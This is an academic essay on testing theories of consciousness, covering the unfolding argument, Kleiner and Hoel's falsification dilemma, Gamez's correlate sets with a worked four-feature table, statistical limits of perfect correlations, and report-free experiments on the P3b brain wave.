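Doerig and colleagues conclude that researchers can't link consciousness to causal structure by correlating structure with reports. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the problem as the lack of a necessary correlation between a system's behaviour and the process that supposedly generates consciousness. But a correlation can be reliable in human brains without being necessary, and Doerig and colleagues grant that phi may track wakefulness in people. They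 explain that feedback helps because the brain has to fit inside a skull, and feedback lets it do more with fewer neurons.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Doerig and colleagues thought that theories about functions escape their argument. They sketched a feedforward workspace that copies its contents from layer to layer, so that other networks can still use them. In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argued that the problem affects nearly all theories and comes from the way researchers test them.

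A test compares the experience a theory predicts from internal data, such as a brain scan, with the experience researchers infer from the subject's report. If the two disagree, the theory has failed. Kleiner and Hoel first suppose that the internal data can vary independently of the report, and that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions. Then if one system reports a cat and its internal data lead to the prediction of a cat, there is another possible system that gives the same report but whose internal data lead to the prediction of a dog. The experimenter infers a cat both times, so at least one prediction is wrong. The same reasoning applies to every possible report, so the theory is already refuted unless every inference from reports is mistaken.

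Suppose instead that the report completely determines the internal data that the theory uses, as it would if the theory held that people experience exactly what they can report. The theory's predictions could then never conflict with the reports, so no experiment could test it. Some versions of workspace theory may have this problem.

Kleiner and Hoel contrast this with temperature. A physicist can test a theory of heat by measuring the motion of molecules and checking the theory's prediction with a thermometer. Consciousness researchers have no second source of evidence like the thermometer, because scans and reports both come from the same physical system.

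Others have disputed how far the dilemma reaches. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, set out to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories allows no such substitutions. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replies by replacing a system with the shortest program that computes the same function. If the replacement changes a theory's prediction, the prediction no longer fits the reports, which stay the same. If such a replacement can never change the prediction, the prediction depends only on outward behaviour and the theory is trivial.

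The two halves of the dilemma do not cover every case, and Kleiner and Hoel themselves look for ways out. They define independence to mean that any internal data can occur with any report. If a correlate causes reports in normal brains, as Gamez assumes, then changing the correlate will tend to change the report, so the two are not independent. The report also does not fix the internal data by definition, because the link between them depends on how brains work, and an experiment could show that it doesn't hold.

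This only works if researchers rely on reports from brains they already accept as conscious. Kleiner and Hoel reject a restriction to humans because, they argue, an animal's behaviour would then tell us nothing, even if it acted as though it were in pain while a theory predicted no pain. Gamez can partly avoid this objection because he would admit animals case by case. Kleiner and Hoel also expect that internal data in human brains can vary while the report stays the same, especially under magnetic stimulation, and Gamez's framework has no general answer to that.

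### How defenders of the theory reply

Supporters of IIT accept that unfolded systems are possible. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch wrote that a feedforward copy of a human brain could pass for human and would be a "perfect" zombie, a system that behaves like us without experiencing anything. They regard behaviour as a good initial guide to consciousness in creatures that evolved. They therefore count reports as evidence of consciousness in such creatures but don't base the theory on them.

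On this view, it is reasonable to trust a person and doubt an unfolded machine that says the same things. Researchers already know that the person has a human brain, and according to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about one published defence, the defenders think it fair to use such knowledge. This gives a reason to doubt the premise that brain activity can't indicate consciousness. It can't do so before any research, but a measure that had closely tracked reports in thousands of normal brains would deserve some trust.

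*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) points out that two systems can have the same inputs and outputs but different internal mechanisms. If consciousness depends on stored states that feed back into themselves, an unfolded copy lacks what consciousness requires, even though it produces the same outputs. This possibility means we can't infer equal consciousness from equal outputs, but it isn't evidence that consciousness depends on feedback.

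In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answered that IIT deprives consciousness of any causal power. They argued that if reports can fail to match experience, we can't trust what people say about their experience. Yet Tononi bases the theory on axioms about what experience is like, which rest on the same kind of first-person evidence. Anyone who accepts the theory would therefore have to reject its axioms.

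The best reply is that the physical structure with high phi does cause reports in a human brain, much as a neural workspace would. A different machine could produce the same words in another way, but that doesn't make our reports unreliable, any more than Gamez's chatbot does. Herzog and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they ask why a report should match the experience if the rest of the brain would respond identically to a feedforward replacement.

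### What the type A test can decide

Phi is a calculated number, so it causes nothing. The neurons it describes pass the type A test, as Gamez's later treatment of physical patterns allows. Some theorists want to count the pattern of causation as a cause too, and *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness* proposes that instances of causation can themselves have effects elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with e-causation, because the pattern has no energy or charge beyond that of the neurons.

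Whether the inserted ham device is type A depends on how the test is worded. Every signal that leads to the report passes through the device, so the device e-causes the report that the system sees a cat. That makes it type A if any report will do, but not if a type A correlate has to be able to cause a report of the experience it accompanies, since nothing the device does leads the system to mention ham.

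Even on this stricter reading, the test can't show whether integration is what matters. The same firing neurons might both form a workspace and have high phi, so they would pass the test under either theory. To separate the two theories, researchers would have to change the integration in a normal brain while keeping the signals to the speech areas, and therefore the subject's reports, the same. Given his assumptions about reports, Gamez would have to count this result against phi, while a defender of IIT could say that the experience had changed and his assumptions did not hold.

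## What a perfect correlation implies: a worked example with four features

Suppose that researchers varied integration separately from the workspace and found that one of the two accompanied a certain experience in every trial and never occurred without it. A rule from Gamez's 2018 book would then apply: a non-conscious system never contains a correlate set that correlates 100 percent with a conscious state, so every brain that contains such a set is conscious.

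The two versions differ only in scope, because if no unconscious system contains the set, then every system that contains it is conscious, including brains. Gamez's assumptions allow a stronger conclusion than either version. If the set correlates perfectly with seeing a red square, then anyone whose brain contains it should be seeing a red square, not just conscious.

### From normal brains to all brains

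The rule depends on which cases the 100 percent correlation covers. Chalmers points out that a single case can't show a correlation, so anyone who claims one has to specify a range of cases. If the range is every physical system, Gamez's rule follows from his definition of a correlate. The set must be absent whenever the experience is absent, so no system could contain the set and lack the experience. In that case, though, no experiment could show that a set meets the definition, because experimenters can check only systems whose reports they already accept.

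If the range is normally functioning adult brains, experiments can provide evidence of the correlation, but extending it to other brains takes more steps:

1. In normal adult brains, the set occurs when, and only when, the person has the experience.
2. The members of the set are intrinsic properties, so they do not depend on the set's surroundings.
3. Under our laws of nature, physically identical copies of the set go with identical experiences (the supervenience assumption).
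4. Another brain contains a physically identical copy of the set.
5. So the person or animal with that brain has the experience, and is therefore conscious.

Only step 1 comes from experiments on consciousness. Researchers would check step 4 by examining the other brain. Step 3 is an assumption, and Gamez derives step 2 from it. If every copy of the set brings the same experience wherever it occurs, nothing outside the set can matter. For example, if an experience requires a neuron to have a working link to the speech areas, the set has to include the link and whatever is at the other end of it, as well as the neuron.

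Gamez states the supervenience assumption in two forms. The first is that physically identical normal brains have indistinguishable experiences, which would tell researchers only about exact copies of whole brains. The second applies the assumption to the correlate set alone, so differences in the rest of the brain can't change the experience. Someone could accept the first form but reject the second when the proposed correlate is a small brain system, as it usually is. Chalmers thinks a being with exactly his brain state would almost certainly have the same sort of experience, but he doesn't expect a small part of the brain to support the experience on its own.

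Both forms cover only exact copies, and a firing pattern probably never recurs exactly, even in one person. When experimenters say they found the same pattern twice, they mean that the two patterns are similar enough to classify together. Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, call the individual events "tokens" and the classes "types". They complain that neuroscientists and philosophers rarely explain what makes two brain events instances of the same type.

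The derivation needs such an explanation. If researchers describe the set so precisely that only exact copies qualify, they will probably never find it in another brain. A looser description can fit other brains, but the supervenience assumption no longer guarantees that those brains have the experience, so researchers would also need evidence that the remaining physical differences do not affect the experience.

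### Sixteen combinations

To show how researchers would find a correlate set, Gamez imagines a system with only four features, which could be dopamine, haemoglobin, synchronised neural activity and electromagnetic waves. He labels them A to D, but they are W, X, Y and Z here to avoid confusion with type A and type B correlates. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 16 possible combinations. The system has two possible conscious states, which can occur together. State 1 might be seeing a red square and state 2 hearing a tone.

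| Features present | State 1 occurs | State 2 occurs |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| Z | no | no |
| Y | no | yes |
| Y, Z | no | yes |
| X | no | no |
| X, Z | no | no |
| X, Y | no | yes |
| X, Y, Z | no | yes |
| W | no | no |
| W, Z | no | no |
| W, Y | no | yes |
| W, Y, Z | no | yes |
| W, X | yes | no |
| W, X, Z | yes | no |
| W, X, Y | yes | yes |
| W, X, Y, Z | yes | yes |

State 1 occurs in exactly the four rows that have both W and X, so its correlate set is W and X. W alone is not enough, because it is present in eight rows and state 1 occurs in only four of them. Z does not belong in the set, because it is present in only two of the four rows where state 1 occurs. State 2 occurs in exactly the eight rows that have Y, so its correlate set is Y alone. Z is irrelevant to both states, because switching it on or off while the other features stay the same never changes either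 state.

Gamez usually uses "conscious state" to mean everything a person experiences at one moment. The states in the table can occur together, so they must be parts of an experience. If we counted whole experiences instead, there would be three: the square alone, the tone alone, and both at once. The pair W and X would then not correlate perfectly with any of them, because it occurs both when the subject sees only the square and when she also hears the tone. Every brain with W and X would still be conscious, but Gamez's rule would not cover a brain that had W and X without Y.

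Filling in such a table for a real brain would be much harder. Gamez describes an imaginary study of a woman who sees a red square, hears a loud 500-hertz tone and receives an electric shock, all at once. These take up her whole attention, so the experimenter can reproduce roughly the same experience many times. To show that a neural pattern is the whole correlate set, the experimenter has to test the pattern with blood, the pattern without blood, blood without the pattern, and neither. Further tests would have to separate the pattern from the fluid around the brain, the activity of glia and so on.

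The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, reaching 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. Some combinations never occur in a healthy brain. Gamez wrote in 2018 that existing studies had not tried to show that neural patterns form correlate sets by themselves.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

Gamez writes that if A and B correlate 100 percent, A "cannot occur without B". But experimenters learn only that A did not occur without B in the cases they examined. In *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2025) made this difference precise for Chalmers's definition of a correlate.

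Kleiner starts with a list of pairs, each made up of a state of some brain system and a conscious state that occurred with it. One of the conscious states is "none of the others", which also covers having no experience at all. A brain state *can* be sufficient for a conscious state if the list never pairs it with any other conscious state. A system is a candidate if every one of its states can be sufficient for some conscious state, and at least one can be sufficient for a conscious state other than "none of the others". Kleiner then looks for the smallest candidates.

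For state 1 in the table, W alone is not a candidate, because state 1 occurs in only four of the eight rows where W is present. W and X together are a candidate, because state 1 occurs in exactly the rows where both are present. Adding Z would give another candidate, but a larger one, so the method selects W and X.

Now suppose that, by chance, W never occurs without X during the experiment. Four rows are missing, and in the remaining twelve, state 1 occurs exactly when W does. W alone now replaces the pair W and X as the candidate because it is smaller. W correlates perfectly with state 1 in these data, but a brain with W and no X would lack state 1.

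Kleiner adds a condition called "full measure" to get from "can be sufficient" to "is sufficient". The data must include every pairing that can occur between the system's states and conscious states. He proves that a smallest candidate that meets this condition is a correlate. In the example, W fails the condition because W can occur without state 1 and the data contain no such case.

Kleiner suggests a partial check that every state of the system and every conscious state should appear somewhere in the data. W passes this check because the data include cases with and without W, and with and without state 1. But to be sure that no pairing was missing, researchers would need another way to know which pairings were possible. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of subjects they studied. Experiments on healthy adults could at best show that the set cannot occur without the experience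 in a healthy adult brain, and Gamez needs the supervenience assumption to extend this conclusion to all brains.

Researchers therefore have to establish more than a perfect correlation before they apply the rule. The blood-flow pattern in Gamez's fMRI example correlates perfectly with seeing a red square in healthy subjects. If someone could direct blood to the same places in an unconscious person's brain, the pattern would appear without the experience. This wouldn't contradict Gamez's rule, because the pattern is type B and he doesn't count it as a correlate set.

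### Ruling a system in and ruling it out

If researchers find both W and X in a brain like the one in the table, they can conclude that it has state 1 and is conscious. If W or X is missing, they can conclude that state 1 is absent, but not that the brain is unconscious. Twelve of the sixteen rows lack W, X or both. In six of those twelve, Y is present and state 2 occurs, so the brain is still conscious. In the other six, the brain has no experience.

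A missing set therefore rules out one experience but no others. To show that a brain has no experiences, researchers would need to know the correlate set of every possible experience and find that every set was missing. That takes two checks in the imaginary system, but Gamez thinks there are effectively infinitely many conscious states, so nobody could find the sets one by one.

He proposes that scientists look for a compact mathematical theory linking physical states to experiences. For example, he imagines a neuron whose firing rate *r*, in hertz, is related to the intensity *i* of a point of red light in the subject's experience by the formula ln(*r*) = 2*i*. At 7 hertz the intensity is 0.97, and at 20 hertz it is 1.5. With a formula like this, researchers can predict the intensity at firing rates they have never tested.

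At 1 hertz the formula gives an intensity of zero, so a theory can predict that an experience is absent. But this prediction covers only the red light, and the person might still be hearing music. To rule out consciousness entirely, a theory would have to cover every kind of experience, including any that humans never have. Gamez admits that many relationships between consciousness and the physical world might not appear in normal adult human brains.

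On Gamez's definition, being conscious at all has no correlate set in this system, even though each of its two conscious states has one. The system is conscious in ten rows of the table: those with both W and X, those with Y, and those with all three. No set of features is present in all ten and absent from the other six. Researchers could find a single reliable sign of consciousness in a real brain only if all conscious states shared some physical feature that was absent when the brain was unconscious.

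On Chalmers's definition, being conscious would have two correlates here, because W and X together are sufficient for it, and so is Y. His definition therefore lets researchers conclude that a system is conscious but never that it isn't, since a person whose healthy brain lacks one known correlate might still have the experience through another.

Researchers can't rely on Chalmers's definition in a damaged brain, even when they find a correlate there. He argues that damage to one small area further along the pathway could break the correlate's link with experience, even if that area only supports the correlate as the heart supports the brain. Gamez would have to include this area in the true correlate set.

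Kleiner reads Chalmers's definition more strictly, requiring every state of a correlate to be sufficient for some conscious state, where "none of the others" counts as a conscious state. If a system's inactivity is sufficient for having no pain, researchers could rule out pain in a normal brain whenever that system is inactive. But this reading excludes Chalmers's own example of two systems that can each be sufficient for pain, because when one is inactive the person may still be in pain because of the other.

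Polák and Marvan faced a similar choice. They quote a definition by Fink on which all the neural events that correlate with one type of experience share certain features, and these features are necessary, by a law of nature, for being a correlate of that experience. If researchers found no neural events with these features in a brain, they would have reason to deny that it had the experience. Polák and Marvan consider this requirement too strong and ask only for a sufficient mechanism. Yet they also hold that types of experience are identical with types of brain process. If seeing blue is a certain type of brain process, nobody can see blue without it, so their theory seems to imply the necessary condition they rejected.

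### Inhibitors, partial correlations and several routes to one experience

Gamez notes that his rule doesn't apply if something can inhibit consciousness. Suppose that Z, instead of being irrelevant, blocks both experiences. State 1 would then occur in only two of the four rows that have W and X. Researchers would discover this if they tested all sixteen combinations. But if Z never occurs in healthy adults, researchers who studied only healthy adults would see just the eight rows without Z, where W and X still correlate perfectly with state 1. If a disease then produced Z in a patient who had W and X, they would wrongly conclude that the patient was conscious.

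An inhibitor of this kind would also contradict the supervenience assumption, because the healthy person and the patient have identical copies of W and X but only one of them has the experience. Gamez could add the absence of Z to the correlate set, but Z's absence depends on what surrounds W and X, so not all members of the set would be intrinsic. An ordinary anaesthetic doesn't raise this problem if it works by preventing neurons from producing W, because then the full set is absent and the rule doesn't apply.

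Gamez also allows that some correlate sets might correlate only 60 percent with conscious states. This could mean that the conscious state occurs in 60 percent of the cases where the set is present, which would weaken any inference that a system with the set is conscious. Or it could mean that the set is present in 60 percent of the cases where the conscious state occurs, which would weaken any inference that a system without the set is not conscious.

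The first kind of partial correlation is hard to reconcile with supervenience, since identical sets should not be accompanied by the experience only some of the time. A figure of 60 percent would suggest that some reports were wrong, that the researchers had grouped physically different sets together, or that the set was missing something. For example, suppose X is present in 60 of every 100 cases with W. Researchers who didn't know about X would find that state 1 accompanies W 60 percent of the time. In a group of patients who all lacked X, the figure would be zero. Researchers therefore couldn't apply the 60 percent figure to a new group without knowing why the correlation was imperfect.

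Gamez's assumption that each conscious state has exactly one correlate set matters most for ruling out. Suppose the same pain had two correlate sets, W with X and Y alone. A brain with W and X would still be in pain, so ruling in would work as before. But the pain would also occur in six of the twelve rows without the pair, so a missing pair would no longer rule out even this one experience.

There can also be too many sets when a brain area repeats the same information in many cells. If several groups of cells always fire together, each group correlates perfectly with the experience, and the data give no reason to choose one over the others. Chalmers suggests treating such groups as a single correlate unless their activity differs. This is sensible for describing healthy brains, but it leaves researchers unsure what to conclude about a brain that has only some of the groups.

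### What a flawless record is worth

The rule requires a correlation of exactly 100 percent, and no finite number of trials can establish that. Suppose researchers examine *n* independent cases in which the set is present, and the subject has the experience in all of them. If the true rate of exceptions is *p*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

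(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 cases and no exceptions, the bound is about 1 percent, so the researchers still couldn't rule out that one brain in a hundred has the set and lacks the experience. With 3,000 cases and no exceptions, the bound is about 0.1 percent.

This bound covers only one direction. To show that the experience never occurs without the set, researchers have to count the cases in which the experience occurs. In the earlier example, an fMRI pattern appeared in all 50 displays in which the subject saw a red square and in none of the other 50. Those results are compatible with exception rates of up to about 6 percent in each direction.

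The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred trials on ten people provide only ten independent tests of how people differ. If the exceptions were people whose brains work differently, the upper bound on the share of such people would be about 26 percent, using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for numbers this small. The bound applies only to the population the researchers sampled. If they tested only healthy adults, they have no bound for patients with brain damage.

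Faulty reports also complicate the count. If subjects press the wrong button in one trial in a hundred, even a perfect correlate will seem to have about three exceptions in 300 trials, and the chance of seeing no exceptions is only about 5 percent. Researchers would have to decide which exceptions are reporting mistakes, and they could make an imperfect correlate look perfect by explaining away every exception.

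How a small error rate affects a conclusion depends on how likely consciousness was to begin with. Suppose a sign appears in 95 percent of conscious cases and 5 percent of unconscious ones. If half of 10,000 cases are conscious, the sign appears in 4,750 conscious cases and 250 unconscious ones. The probability that a case with the sign is conscious is then 4,750 ÷ 5,000, or 0.95.

If only 1 percent of the cases are conscious, a case with the sign is much less likely to be conscious. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are conscious, and 95 of these have the sign. The other 9,900 are unconscious, and 495 of them also have it. The probability that a case with the sign is conscious is therefore 95 ÷ 590, or about 0.16. The base rate also matters when researchers try to rule consciousness out. If 99 percent of the cases are conscious, a case without the sign still has a probability of about 0.84 of being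 conscious.

If a sign were perfect, the starting probability would not matter, as long as it was neither zero nor one. But a flawless record doesn't show that a sign is perfect. If a sign appeared in every conscious case and in none of 300 independent unconscious ones, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, with a starting probability of 0.01, finding the sign would raise the probability of consciousness only to about 0.5.

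## Brain activity with and without reports: separating the correlate from what accompanies it

A feature can correlate perfectly with an experience in healthy brains and still not belong to the correlate set, because a lot of other brain activity regularly accompanies the experience. Before someone sees a red square, signals from the eyes have to reach the right areas, and the brain has to be awake enough to use them. Afterwards, the brain may store a memory of the square, choose an answer and prepare a button press. Most of this happens when the subject sees the square and not when she misses it, so researchers who only compare the two kinds of trial will pick it up too.

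Researchers distinguish an experience's prerequisites, the brain activity it relies on, from its consequences, the activity that results from it. Gamez holds that if someone could produce the correlate set in a person without its usual prerequisites and consequences, that person would be conscious in exactly the same way. Nobody can do this yet, so he lists several indirect methods.

### What each method can remove

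Binocular rivalry keeps the pictures the same while the experience changes, so comparing brain activity across the change excludes activity that depends only on the pictures. Activity that leads to the report remains, because when a monkey's experience switches from horizontal to vertical stripes, the activity of the neurons that prepare its next bar press changes too.

In masking, a second picture follows the first so quickly that the subject doesn't see the first. If a brain area still responds to the unseen picture, that kind of response is not enough for seeing it. But the area might still belong to the correlate if seeing needs a stronger or longer response there. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) also warn that consciousness often goes along with stronger signals and better performance, so a difference between seen and unseen trials may reflect either of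 these.

Researchers can compare seeing an object with imagining or remembering it. Activity that occurs in both cases probably isn't caused by input from the eyes, but it could include the processes for describing what was seen or imagined. The comparison may also discard too much. An imagined red square usually looks fainter than a real one, and the activity that accounts for the difference presumably belongs to the correlate of seeing.

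Researchers can also disable an area, for instance with a magnetic pulse. If the experience stays the same, the area was not part of its correlate, but if the experience disappears, the area may have been part of the correlate or only a prerequisite. To find out which, Gamez suggests replacing what the area provided. For example, researchers could switch off the brainstem network that keeps cortical neurons close to firing and use a chemical to produce the same effect. If the experience returned, the network would not belong to the correlate set. But Gamez's platinum standard excludes brains that contain unusual chemicals, so researchers would need a further assumption before they could believe the subject's reports.

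To remove the reporting stages, Gamez proposes that subjects report the same experience in different ways, such as speaking, signing or writing, and after short and long delays. The correlate should stay much the same while the activity specific to each method changes. *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* describes a similar experiment on hearing, in which neither the early nor the late brain response that accompanies awareness of a sound depended on having to respond by hand. Both responses could still depend on reporting in general, because every way of reporting requires the subject to remember something and decide what to answer. Gamez points out that synchronised firing might be necessary for any report and have nothing to do with consciousness.

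The correlate should come after the unconscious sensory stages and before the reporting stages, which narrows the search. But information about the square passes through many stages in different forms, and several of these stages could fall within that interval.

Researchers could also start from the muscles that make the report and trace its causes backwards through the brain. Gamez says they should stop just before the unconscious sensory stages. They would need another method to know where those stages end, because the correlate would look like any other link in the chain. He also says the resolution of present instruments is completely inadequate for separating the stages.

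Kleiner blames part of the problem on comparing only "seen" with "unseen". Suppose a subject can see a stimulus in two different ways or not at all, and a memory process starts whenever she sees anything. The process is the same for both ways of seeing, so it can't determine which experience she has. Comparing the two experiences can therefore exclude processes that respond to any experience, but it can't exclude a plan to say "horizontal", which differs from a plan to say "vertical" just as the experiences do.

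Kleiner also expects the requirement that a correlate be minimal to exclude prerequisites and consequences. It will exclude a consequence that researchers have included in a larger system with the correlate. But if the consequence occurs in a separate area from the correlate and follows the experience every time, neither area contains the other, so both could count as minimal.

### A brain wave that seemed to mark awareness

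The best-studied example of this problem is the P3b, a slow positive brain wave over the middle and back of the head that begins roughly a third of a second after a stimulus. Researchers measure it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Single recordings are noisy, so they average many of them, lined up at the moment the stimulus appears.

Many experimenters found a P3b when subjects saw a stimulus and none when they missed it, and several groups proposed the wave as a marker of awareness. The P3b also fit workspace theory, which predicts a late burst of activity across distant parts of the cortex when information enters the workspace.

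If researchers ask about every stimulus, they can't tell whether the P3b would have occurred without the question. Only a subject who saw the stimulus has something to hold in memory and base her answer on. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting*, compared this problem to finding out when the light inside a refrigerator is on, since anyone who opens the door to check will find it on.

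Pitts had already tried to avoid this problem in an experiment with three phases. In the first, subjects did a distracting task while squares made of short lines appeared in the middle of the display more than 200 times. About half the subjects didn't notice the squares. The experimenters then asked about them. The task stayed the same in the second phase, but because of the questions, everyone now noticed the squares. In the third phase, the task was about the squares.

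The P3b appeared only in the third phase, when the squares mattered to the task. So did a burst of fast rhythmic activity in the gamma band, which includes the 40-hertz rhythm that some researchers had linked to consciousness. Cleeremans and colleagues write that this proposal has since fallen out of favour.

*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* raises an objection to this method. Subjects did not say what they had noticed until the end of a block of 600 trials, so they were generalising from memories of irrelevant events that had happened, on average, more than five minutes earlier. A subject who remembered seeing squares might have missed many of them.

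### Crossing awareness with relevance

The three phases also left out one combination, a stimulus that matters to the task but goes unseen. Pitts and colleagues included it in their 2014 experiment. Subjects watched a grid of 400 short white lines that kept changing direction. Sometimes the lines formed a square or a diamond, and sometimes three or four of them turned red. Each pattern lasted either 300 milliseconds, which made it easy to see, or about 16 milliseconds before new random lines masked it.

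In some blocks the subjects pressed a button for diamonds, and in others, the colour task, for three red lines. The researchers analysed only the squares and the sets of four red lines, which never required a press. Squares were relevant only during the diamond task, when subjects had to tell them apart from diamonds, and the sets of four red lines were relevant only during the colour task.

Pitts and colleagues recruited 26 people and analysed the data from 18. They excluded three for noisy recordings and five for detecting at least one of the briefest colour patterns in a test afterwards. The table gives the average size of two waves in microvolts, after subtracting the response to random lines. The earlier wave, called the visual awareness negativity, is a negative voltage at the back of the head at 200 to 240 milliseconds. A dash means no statistically significant response.

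| Stimulus | P3b, square | P3b, red lines | Earlier wave, square | Earlier wave, red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, relevant | 7.72 | 8.28 | −3.19 | −5.77 |
| Seen, irrelevant | – | 1.73 | −1.58 | −3.56 |
| Unseen, relevant | – | 1.31 | – | – |
| Unseen, irrelevant | – | – | – | – |

The P3b was large only when subjects saw a stimulus that mattered to the task. It was absent for squares they could easily see but didn't need, so it doesn't seem necessary for awareness. A small P3b also followed red lines that subjects had apparently not seen, so it may not be sufficient either.

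Pitts and colleagues are cautious about both results. A small P3b for the irrelevant squares could have been too weak to detect, or subjects might have glimpsed only some of the squares. The researchers suggest occasionally interrupting a future experiment with a surprise question about the last stimulus. The questions would have to be rare, because subjects who expected them would start to treat every stimulus as relevant.

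Occasional clear sightings are an unlikely explanation for the P3b for unseen red lines. If a clearly seen pattern adds 8.28 microvolts and an unseen one adds nothing, subjects would have to see about 16 percent of the brief patterns to produce an average of 1.31. Someone who saw that many would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all 30 in the later test, and the researchers excluded anyone who detected even one. The subjects could still have been faintly or partly aware of some red lines without recognising them.

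### When nobody asks

Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the neural correlates of perceptual awareness and post-perceptual processing*, tested more directly the effect of reporting. They showed people pictures of animals and objects and used masks to make some visible and others invisible. Subjects reported what they saw on half the trials. There was a strong P3b on those trials and none on the others. Cohen (2024) adds that activity across frontal and parietal areas, another proposed sign of consciousness, has also disappeared in experiments without reports.

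People might pay less attention when they don't have to report what they perceive, so conditions with and without reports could differ in attention as well as in reporting. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* describes the earlier results as "not yet conclusive" and presents further experiments in which the size of the P3b did not vary with how strongly people perceived the stimuli.

Evidence also comes from experiments in which subjects did report. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* cites a study of touch in which the P3b tracked whether people felt a stimulus when their task was to detect it, but not when they had to match touches with visual stimuli. In the matching task, the absence of a touch mattered as much as its presence.

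*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* describes a video-game experiment in which players were prompted for a report about half a second after the stimulus. The P3b came 300 to 500 milliseconds after the prompt. On trials without reports, it didn't occur, while two earlier responses remained. The players had presumably seen the stimulus before the prompt appeared, so it is hard to maintain that the P3b is part of seeing the stimulus.

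These results are good evidence that the P3b is not part of the correlate of seeing, but they don't show what the correlate is. The visual awareness negativity occurred in every seen condition of the 2014 experiment and in no unseen one, but it was larger when the stimulus was relevant. Pitts and colleagues accept that it may reflect attention to an object rather than awareness of it, in which case EEG may not yet have found any correlate of awareness. The video-game result also suggests that a second stage of processing, after this wave, may be necessary for awareness.

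Removing the report does not remove everything that follows an experience. A person who isn't asked about a picture of a dog may still recognise it, remember it and think about it. Researchers also still rely on reports to some extent. Some have inferred which picture a person sees in binocular rivalry from eye movements and pupil size, but they first had to check these signs against button presses. Pitts and colleagues assumed that their subjects saw the 300-millisecond patterns because people reported such patterns about 98 percent of the time when asked.

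Experimenters can also vary how long an experience lasts. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and integrated information theory, which it had designed with supporters of both. The 256 participants saw clearly visible pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Some visual areas at the back of the brain stayed active for about as long as the picture was shown. Frontal areas carried some information about the pictures but generally lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when a picture disappeared. The consortium also did not find the lasting synchrony within the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

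Duration can help exclude activity too brief to accompany the whole experience, but it can't isolate the correlate, because unconscious sensory activity may also last as long as the picture. The participants saw the pictures clearly, so this comparison did not contrast seen and unseen pictures.

### Experiences that people could have reported

Gamez requires a correlate to be able to cause reports, but some of the most informative experiments don't ask subjects for reports. His requirement is compatible with these experiments if a correlate only has to be *able* to cause a report, since a subject who sees a square that is irrelevant to the task could report it if asked.

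The neurons that produce the P3b may well help to cause reports. In the 2014 experiment, the P3b occurred at 380 to 480 milliseconds, before the average button press for a target at about 540 to 560 milliseconds. So unlike the late fMRI pattern, which fails because it can't cause the report, the activity behind the P3b fails because it can be absent when the person has the experience.

Experiments without reports can't show by themselves that the remaining activity is type A. Researchers also need some trials in which they unexpectedly ask for a report. If the same early activity occurs whether or not they ask, and people can answer when asked, then that activity is at least available to help cause the answer. To show that it does help, researchers would still have to intervene, for example by disrupting the activity just before the question.

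### Block's case for experience without access

All of these subjects could have reported their experiences. In *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (2005) argued that people may also have experiences they can't report. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what differs between experiencing red and experiencing green, from access consciousness, in which information becomes available for reasoning, memory, decisions and speech. He thinks the two have different neural correlates.

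Block's candidate for the experience of motion is activity in the visual area MT/V5 that feeds back to the primary visual cortex. Magnetic pulses to MT/V5 can make people see moving flashes of light. When experimenters sent another pulse to the primary visual cortex 5 to 45 milliseconds later, all the subjects said the flashes were mostly stationary, which suggests that the feedback matters. Block's candidate for access is the activation of frontal and parietal areas by visual areas.

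Representations compete to enter the workspace, and Block thinks a representation of motion that fails to enter might still have the feedback needed for an experience. The person would then experience the motion without being able to report it.

His main neural evidence comes from monkeys trained to look towards a target if there was one and otherwise to keep their eyes still. When the target was easy to see, neurons in the primary visual cortex gave an extra response to it only on trials where the monkey looked towards it. When the experimenters made the target harder to see, or included more trials with no target, the extra response was about the same whether or not the monkey looked. When the target was faint but present on every trial, the extra response again occurred only when the monkey looked.

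Block explains this with signal detection theory, which separates the strength of a signal from how strong it has to be before someone acts on it. The monkeys became less willing to respond when targets were often absent, so a signal could occur without the monkey acting on it. Block finds it plausible that the extra brain response indicates an experience, partly because it disappears under anaesthesia.

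Block makes a similar argument about people. In one task, experimenters briefly showed a word such as "reason" and asked subjects to complete "rea" with any other ending. When the word appeared for 50 milliseconds, people used the forbidden ending more often than expected by chance. They got better at avoiding it when they started with 15 dollars and lost a dollar for each error. Block suggests that they had a weak experience of the word, too faint for them to believe they had seen it but strong enough to use when mistakes cost them money.

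These results show that a signal can be present without a report, but not that the signal was conscious. The monkey's extra response and the faint trace of the word could both have been unconscious information that influences behaviour only when it is strong enough or the stakes are high enough. Pitts and colleagues use the word "pre-conscious" for such processing, which a person can't report even when asked. Even a response that disappears under anaesthesia could be unconscious, since anaesthetics may also stop a good deal of unconscious processing.

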